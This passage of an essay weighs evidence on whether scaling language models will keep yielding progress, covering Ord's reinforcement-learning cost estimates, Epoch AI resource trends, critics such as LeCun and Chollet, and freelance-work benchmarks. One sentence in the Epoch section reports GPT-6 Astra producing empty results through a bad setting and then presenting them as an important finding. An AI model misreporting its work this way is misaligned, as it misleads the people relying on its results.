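Hubert Dreyfus made a more general case against forecasts like Lenat's in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, is to treat an early success as the first step towards a distant goal, as if only more steps of the same kind remained. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a landing on the moon.

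In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, but chess programs did eventually succeed through massive search, a method that Simon and Newell would have recognised.

Dreyfus's warning applies to anyone who sees a model prove a theorem and infers that general intelligence must be close. It has less force against a forecast of the next stretch of a measured curve, such as Marin's prediction of a model's loss to within 0.2%. His argument implies that this kind of progress has a limit, but it doesn't establish where that limit is, so it gives no reason to expect progress to stop soon.

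### The price of each further gain

Developers themselves accept that returns diminish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each tenfold increase in resources yields roughly the same gain, and spending must grow exponentially to sustain steady progress. Altman thought the spending would be worthwhile because each equal step in intelligence is worth much more than the last.

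The philosopher Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, is less optimistic about the price. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he examined reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. A developer can improve such a model by giving it more reinforcement learning (RL) or by letting it write more working each time someone uses it. Ord compared the two using charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model:

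- With 100 times as much computation during use, o1's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%.
- With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much.

A later OpenAI chart supports the second estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold from the early training of o1 to that of its successor, o3.

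Ord then estimated how much more computation it would take to match the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next. Each generation had used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the last. Other researchers had estimated that the same improvement would take about 1,000 times as much computation during use. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, so Ord estimated that it would take about a million times as much.

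Scaling up reinforcement learning was inexpensive at first only because developers started with so little of it. If it accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, using ten times as much raises the total by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. He concluded that developers may have "lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence."

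Ord's figures are rough because they come from one company's charts, which have no numbers on the computation axis, and mainly from one kind of test. Developers also have a strong incentive to replace such a wasteful training method with a better one. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled too, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model resulted from major investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

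Models improved greatly in the year after Ord wrote, so his conclusion now looks too pessimistic, but his point about costs may still be right. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a version of his argument written for researchers, predicts that most further gains from this kind of training will require much longer reasoning. The developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning raises the cost of every use of the model.

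### Text, chips and money

Epoch AI also tracks the growth of the resources behind large models, and a separate Epoch AI analysis gives the growth in the length of training runs:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computation for training a leading model | 5× |
| Cost of training it | 3.5× |
| Length of the training run | 1.4× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5× |

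These rates can't all continue indefinitely. Computation per run grows by a factor of 5 a year, and longer runs supply a factor of 1.4, so the computing power of the chips in a run has to grow by a factor of 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6, a year. The computing power of the world's chips grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year, so a single run's share of it doubles about every two years.

The leading companies can keep up this growth in computing power for a while, because Epoch AI estimates that they don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power. Once they do, their growth will depend on total production of computing hardware. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and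 that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

Rising costs lead to a similar conclusion. If the cost of a training run keeps multiplying by 3.5 each year, it will grow from $1 billion to $1 trillion in five and a half years. Electricity seems less likely to stop growth soon. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use, and companies can build one of that size in about two years. Epoch AI expects the trends in computation, cost and power to continue through 2030.

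Text may run short sooner. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use it all between 2026 and 2032. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If training text more than doubles every year, as it would if networks and text grew equally, it will reach 300 trillion tokens in less than four years. Developers can reuse text a few times or have models write more, but Rogers's doubt about whether generated text can supply new facts applies here.

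These limits would make further growth slower and more expensive rather than stop it suddenly. Cyc's builders would have recognised that problem, but Cyc never grew quickly, so we can learn little from its history about what happens when fast growth slows.

### Critics who expect something to be missing

Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the race for scale as a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the field was returning to research. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said researchers now had much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people do.

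A few days after the interview, Sutskever wrote that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. He was correcting the claim that he had predicted scaling would stop working, which people often cite the interview for. He runs a company that is looking for the missing part, so he has a stake in saying there is one. His claim is also hard to test, since any remaining weakness could count as the missing part.

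Yann LeCun thinks that human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world, and that text can't supply one. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have read. Around the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company, which is building systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world in abstract terms rather than in every detail.

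Recent models have done better at physical tasks than this view suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots on tasks it was never explicitly trained for. On a public test with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most systems designed for controlling robots. The model is still far less skilled than a four-year-old, and its training wasn't limited to text, but these results are some evidence that general training carries over to physical tasks.

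François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In 2025 he pointed out that models had grown about 50,000-fold since 2019, while their scores on his first test had risen only from zero to around 10%. Scores then rose sharply when models began to reason at length about each puzzle. This is among the best evidence that a change in method can achieve what size alone did not. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 fits this too, because the way OpenAI preserved the model's reasoning between moves made a large difference.

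Gary Marcus argues that language models need explicit symbols and rules. In 2025 he claimed that models that write and run code partly vindicated him, since a program is a set of explicit rules. The mathematics projects that combine models with Lean support his argument. But a language model writes these programs and proofs, whereas people wrote Cyc's rules, so a larger and better-trained network may also produce better rules.

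### Forecasts of a halt

In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, Marcus announced that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Even Branwen had wrongly expected the loss curve to bend before networks reached GPT-3's size. In mid-2026, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that scores on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work, had "barely moved" from 2.5% and were still below 5%, but within weeks, by July, the top score had reached 16.1%.

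Lenat repeatedly forecast that Cyc would take off, and sceptics have repeatedly forecast that language models would stall. In both cases, expecting the next few years to resemble the last few would have been more accurate. These failures don't prove that the next such forecast will also fail. Still, if recent trends are the best guide, we should expect further gains from language models for now. We can't use this reasoning to predict when a trend will end, and it doesn't support a forecast of a sudden leap to general intelligence.

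The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of the trend, combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best score has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, as we would expect from Altman's logarithm when computation grows by the same factor every year. The gains have thus continued for two years without slowing, though their cost has risen rapidly.

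### How much of the progress is scale

The index gives a first indication of how much of this progress came from something else. Epoch AI finds that models without long reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. If progress would have been that slow without reasoning models, then reasoning models account for 8 of the 14 points, or nearly 60%. Training computation grew by about the same factor each year before and after 2024, so faster growth in training can't easily explain the difference.

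The remaining 6 points aren't all due to scale, because developers also improved their training text and network designs. The other 8 aren't all due to new ideas either, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a great deal of computation. Ord had earlier tried to separate the effects of reinforcement learning and long reasoning in a first-generation reasoning model. Reinforcement learning alone gave the model a noticeable boost, but most of the gain came from letting it write out about 30 times as much reasoning.

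In the best-known study of the older kind of progress, published in 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance at predicting text about every eight months, but they still attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement to increased computation. Their study measured pretraining loss and ended before reasoning models appeared, so the two results are compatible. Scale probably accounted for most of the progress in predicting text until 2023, and for a smaller share of the progress on difficult tasks since then.

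If the index depended only on training computation, and that computation grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the index would gain 8 points a year instead of 14. For models without long reasoning, the gain would fall from 6 points a year to between 3 and 4. These estimates assume that everything besides computation stays the same, which has never been true.

The newest models make the question harder still. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, describes GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model from its giant Stargate data centres and as "lightly looped", meaning that data passes through some layers more than once. So its size, design and training probably all changed together. Developers have also given models tools and had several agents work on the same task. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as raw computing power.

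### Performance on real work

Benchmarks with short, definite answers are weak evidence of general intelligence. The Remote Labor Index is a better test because it uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

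| Date | Model or agent | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Clark (2026) reports the July scores in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, and Anthropic reports the November scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz singles out the latest rise as large and important, and thinks it shows that Fable 5.2 can do things that were impossible before.

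Some of the earlier rise came from how the testers ran the models. In the July tests, 新智元 reports, one agent did the work while another inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The testers allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. They completed 218 of the 240 projects with Fable 5, though its score would still have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22. A sixteenfold improvement in thirteen months is real progress in what people can get AI to do, but it doesn't measure how much larger networks add.

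The results are also too uneven for general intelligence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, yet it completes only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the index. Even a high score on the index would leave much untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its projects are well defined and largely self-contained, unlike most jobs.

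Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results on the points they would expect an employee's work to satisfy. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each satisfied 65% of the points on average, but neither completed any task well enough for the work to be accepted. In one experiment, Astra set the limit on other models' answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty results as an important finding about those models.

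By November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

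A model can improve a good deal while still scoring zero acceptable tasks. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it meets each requirement 65% of the time, about 1% of its work will meet all ten. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Acceptable work could therefore become common quite suddenly, although the requirements aren't really independent and the last ones may be much harder than the rest. Epoch AI has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually does it well enough. Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

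Other tests from mid-2026 give quite different impressions of what models could do. Claude Fable 5 led AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, but The Decoder reports that it fully solved only 3% of the tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test from the University of California, Berkeley, on which agents completed about one task in four. We therefore can't judge from any single percentage how close models are to general competence.

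### What AI researchers expect

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society of AI researchers, published a survey with 475 respondents. It found that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

Most of the respondents worked at universities, where few people can train the largest models. They therefore had less reason to promote scaling than company researchers do, but also knew less about unpublished results. They answered before nearly all the scores in this section were published, and some may have changed their minds since. They could also have understood "current approaches" differently. Someone who included long reasoning and reinforcement learning was rejecting a much broader claim than someone who thought only of pretraining.

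Some people close to the newest models think general intelligence is near or already here. Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies the use of AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" or "jagged" general intelligence, meaning that its abilities are very uneven. Neither opinion is about scale alone, since both models also depend on newer training methods.

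The AAAI survey had no question about whether larger models would keep improving. Someone could agree with the 76%, as Sutskever roughly does, and still expect years of further gains from scale.
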